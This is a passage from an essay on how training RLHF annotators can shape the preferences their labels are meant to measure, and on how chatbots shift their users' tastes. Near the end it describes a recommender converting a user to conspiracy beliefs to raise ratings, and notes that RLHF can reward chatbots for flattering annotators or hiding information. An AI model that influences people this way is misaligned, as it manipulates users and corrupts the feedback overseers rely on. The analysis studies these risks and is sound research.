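In the driving game, the researchers had set the official payoffs, so they could check the learned payoffs against them. They worked out how a driver would behave under the learned payoffs, then scored that driving by the official ones, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1. They found that partial-return training had improved the fit but often led the program to learn poor payoffs. With real chatbot replies, such as a letter of condolence, they would have seen only the better fit, because there is no official score for those replies.

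As a partial check, a company could borrow the laboratory method and ask annotators to judge replies for an imaginary client with written priorities, such as caring twice as much about accuracy as about friendliness. If the company can recover roughly that ratio from their labels, the annotators can apply the rule they were taught to realistic text. The check wouldn't show whether they apply that rule to their own values when they have no client.

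Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend collecting separate sets of answers from people trained in different rules, because each rule brings out different information. They propose this for another purpose, but it could go further as a test of whether training changes values. A company could randomly train half its annotators to judge how much a reply has helped the user so far, and the other half to judge how well it sets the user up for the rest of the conversation, then analyse each half's answers with the formula for its rule. If training changes only the response rule, the two analyses should recover similar values. If they recover very different values, either the training changed more than the response rule or people didn't follow their rule. Agreement would be less conclusive, because both kinds of training might have shifted people's values in the same direction.

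A third check uses people who never had the training. The company could build one chatbot from trained annotators' labels and another from untrained annotators' labels, then let members of the public use both for a month, without knowing which is which, and choose one to keep. If most kept the one built from trained labels, the training would have captured something they want. Their choice couldn't just repeat what the training taught, since they never had it, and they would have to keep using the chatbot they chose. But this check measures the public's preferences, which might differ from the annotators' own.

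Even the untrained annotators would not provide a neutral baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes designing the screen on which people compare replies as more art than science, because the effects of subtle changes are "not well-studied". Untrained annotators still answer a particular question in a particular layout, so comparing them with trained annotators can show what the training added but not what people would have said without any influence.

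### What the annotators are there to do

Whether these distortions matter depends on what a company wants from its annotators. In "extension", one of three roles Coyne distinguishes, annotators apply the designers' own standard. The researchers who built InstructGPT acknowledged this when they wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They therefore did not claim to have measured what their annotators wanted.

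Annotators may instead provide *evidence* that the designers lack, about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has such authority, but a randomly chosen, representative group might, like a small legislature. The table uses Coyne's examples to compare the effects of training people towards the designers' answers.

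| Annotators' role | A question they might face | Effect of training towards the designers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Helps them do the job |
| Give evidence about a fact | Is this dose of medication correct? | Depends on whether the designers are right |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Spoils the evidence |
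| Decide on behalf of a public | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | Undermines their authority |

Even on factual questions, training that makes each annotator more accurate can make their majority vote less accurate. Suppose five annotators each judge correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. If the company then teaches all five a rule that gives the correct answer 75% of the time, each annotator improves, but they now make the same mistakes, so the majority vote is right only 75% of the time.

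When a company wants to measure a community's views, the effect of training annotators depends largely on how it words the question. If it asks annotators whether they are offended and treats them as a sample of the community, training their reactions defeats the purpose. But if it asks "Would most people find this offensive?", an annotator can answer yes without being offended herself. Showing her survey results about what offends people might improve her answers and needn't change her own view.

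Authority is the hardest role to combine with training. Coyne argues that annotators' authority depends on their independence, which a company removes if it selects them for agreeing with the designers, calibrates them with worked examples or overrules them when they differ. A parliament would have the same problem if its members had to pass a test of agreement with the government.

Coyne argues that annotators could have independent authority even though the designers choose the questions and pay the wages, because governments also set up agencies and then let them make decisions independently. The argument is fair in principle, but it requires the company to accept verdicts it dislikes.

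Companies are most likely to mislead people when they describe the raters' role one way and organise the work another way. Coyne warns that a company can seem to pass responsibility to experts or the public while keeping control of the answers. A company that reports "People prefer these replies" implies that it discovered a preference. "People we trained to apply our guidelines chose these replies" may describe the same labels, but it doesn't imply that anyone would have chosen those replies without that training.

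Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions, so a company might train annotators thoroughly to judge tone but not train them on political questions. The experiments on habit and repetition suggest that the company should also use different people for each. An annotator who spends her mornings applying the company's idea of a good tone may still apply some of it when she judges political questions in the afternoon.

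### Training as education

One can defend deliberate shaping even when a company wants to know what people value, because a person's first reaction may not be the best guide to her values. Jurors give their verdict after hearing the evidence, and few people think this makes the verdict less their own. An annotator who has never thought about how a grieving person might take a joke could pick the funnier of two replies, then regret it once someone explained. If training supplies such knowledge, or practice in noticing what she already cares about, her later answers may represent her better.

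This defence is persuasive when training gives people facts, or arguments on both sides, and lets them draw their own conclusions, but much less so when training gives them a rule and corrects them for breaking it. The student Lichtenstein questioned about his bets could have become consistent in several ways, and a trainer who insisted on one would have been choosing for him.

It would help to have a test for influence that the person herself should welcome. Carroll and colleagues propose one for the behaviour of AI systems. They call a way of behaving, π, *unambiguously desirable* if

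EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here π₀ means doing nothing, and θ is any state of mind the person could reach, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. EU_θ is how good she would expect the results to be if she were in that state. In other words, she would consider the influence at least as good as no influence before it, after it, and in any other state of mind she could have reached.

The same test applies to training annotators. Suppose a company teaches an annotator how screen-reading software handles long tables. She already wants replies to be useful to blind people, so she would welcome the lesson beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Now suppose a month of training would make her value brevity for its own sake. If she would have refused this beforehand, the training fails the test, even if she is grateful for it afterwards.

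The test is so strict that, as Carroll and colleagues concede, doing nothing is sometimes the only behaviour that passes. A person with a strong prejudice might object in advance to a lesson that would make her fairer, and most of us would still want her to have it. Training that fails the test may still be acceptable, but the company can't justify it by citing the annotator's own approval.

To find out what she would welcome beforehand, the company has to tell her what it intends, but the practice of telling annotators about risks is not well developed. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of people who design tasks involving harmful content, notes that disclosure is often left to individual judgment and that it is uncertain whether warnings support informed consent. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) used design sessions with 29 task designers, workers and platform representatives to explore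 how to disclose such risks better. Both studies concerned exposure to upsetting material, a danger people can at least picture before they accept a task.

A change in one's preferences is harder to warn about, because nobody can yet say how likely it is. Someone who agrees to compare replies for a month probably hasn't considered that she might come to dislike her friends' long letters. A company could still tell her which qualities it will train her to favour, and that people who trained an AI in an experiment kept refusing unfair offers after the training ended. If she then took the job, she would at least have consented to the possibility that her preferences would change.

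In those same experiments, people answered differently once they learned that they were training an AI. A company that is honest about this may therefore be unable to find out how people would have answered without knowing. It can still measure the added effect of training people by telling everyone the same thing and then training only a randomly chosen half.

### When a model's users judge its successor

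Annotators use chatbots, and so do the people who might replace them. If a chatbot changes what its users like, and some of them then judge the next version's replies, the company will partly be measuring the effects of its earlier product.

Carroll and colleagues express this mathematically. In the standard description of a learning system, each action changes the situation and earns a reward from a fixed reward function. Their version adds the person's state of mind, θ. An action can change θ too, and so change the reward for everything that follows.

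Their example is Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. All of these ratings are sincere. Over three rounds, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 0. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each taken at face value when he gives it, will therefore convert him.

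Collecting new ratings doesn't necessarily correct this. Once Bob believes conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them, and a company that retrains its system on his latest preferences will provide them. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". They also note that standard RLHF can reward a chatbot for winning annotators over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A person who doesn't notice such influence is in a similar position to those who didn't notice that someone had swapped their choices, and may later defend the resulting preference as her own.

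The example is invented, and coming to prefer shorter replies is a far milder change than Bob's. But the process has some experimental support. In 2025, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported that people who interacted with a biased AI system became more biased themselves.

The loop might begin with a slim majority of annotators who prefer short chatbot replies. A company trains a chatbot on their labels, and millions of people get used to its style. When the company recruits new annotators, more of them find long replies tiresome, and they say so consistently and without instruction. The company could reasonably report that it had not trained its annotators and that they agreed with each other more than ever.

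A company could test whether using its chatbot shapes people's preferences by randomly giving some new users a chatbot that writes short replies and others one that writes long replies. After a few months, it would ask both groups to judge the same candidates for the next version. If each group preferred the candidate most like the chatbot it had been using, the labels would partly reflect what the company had already built.
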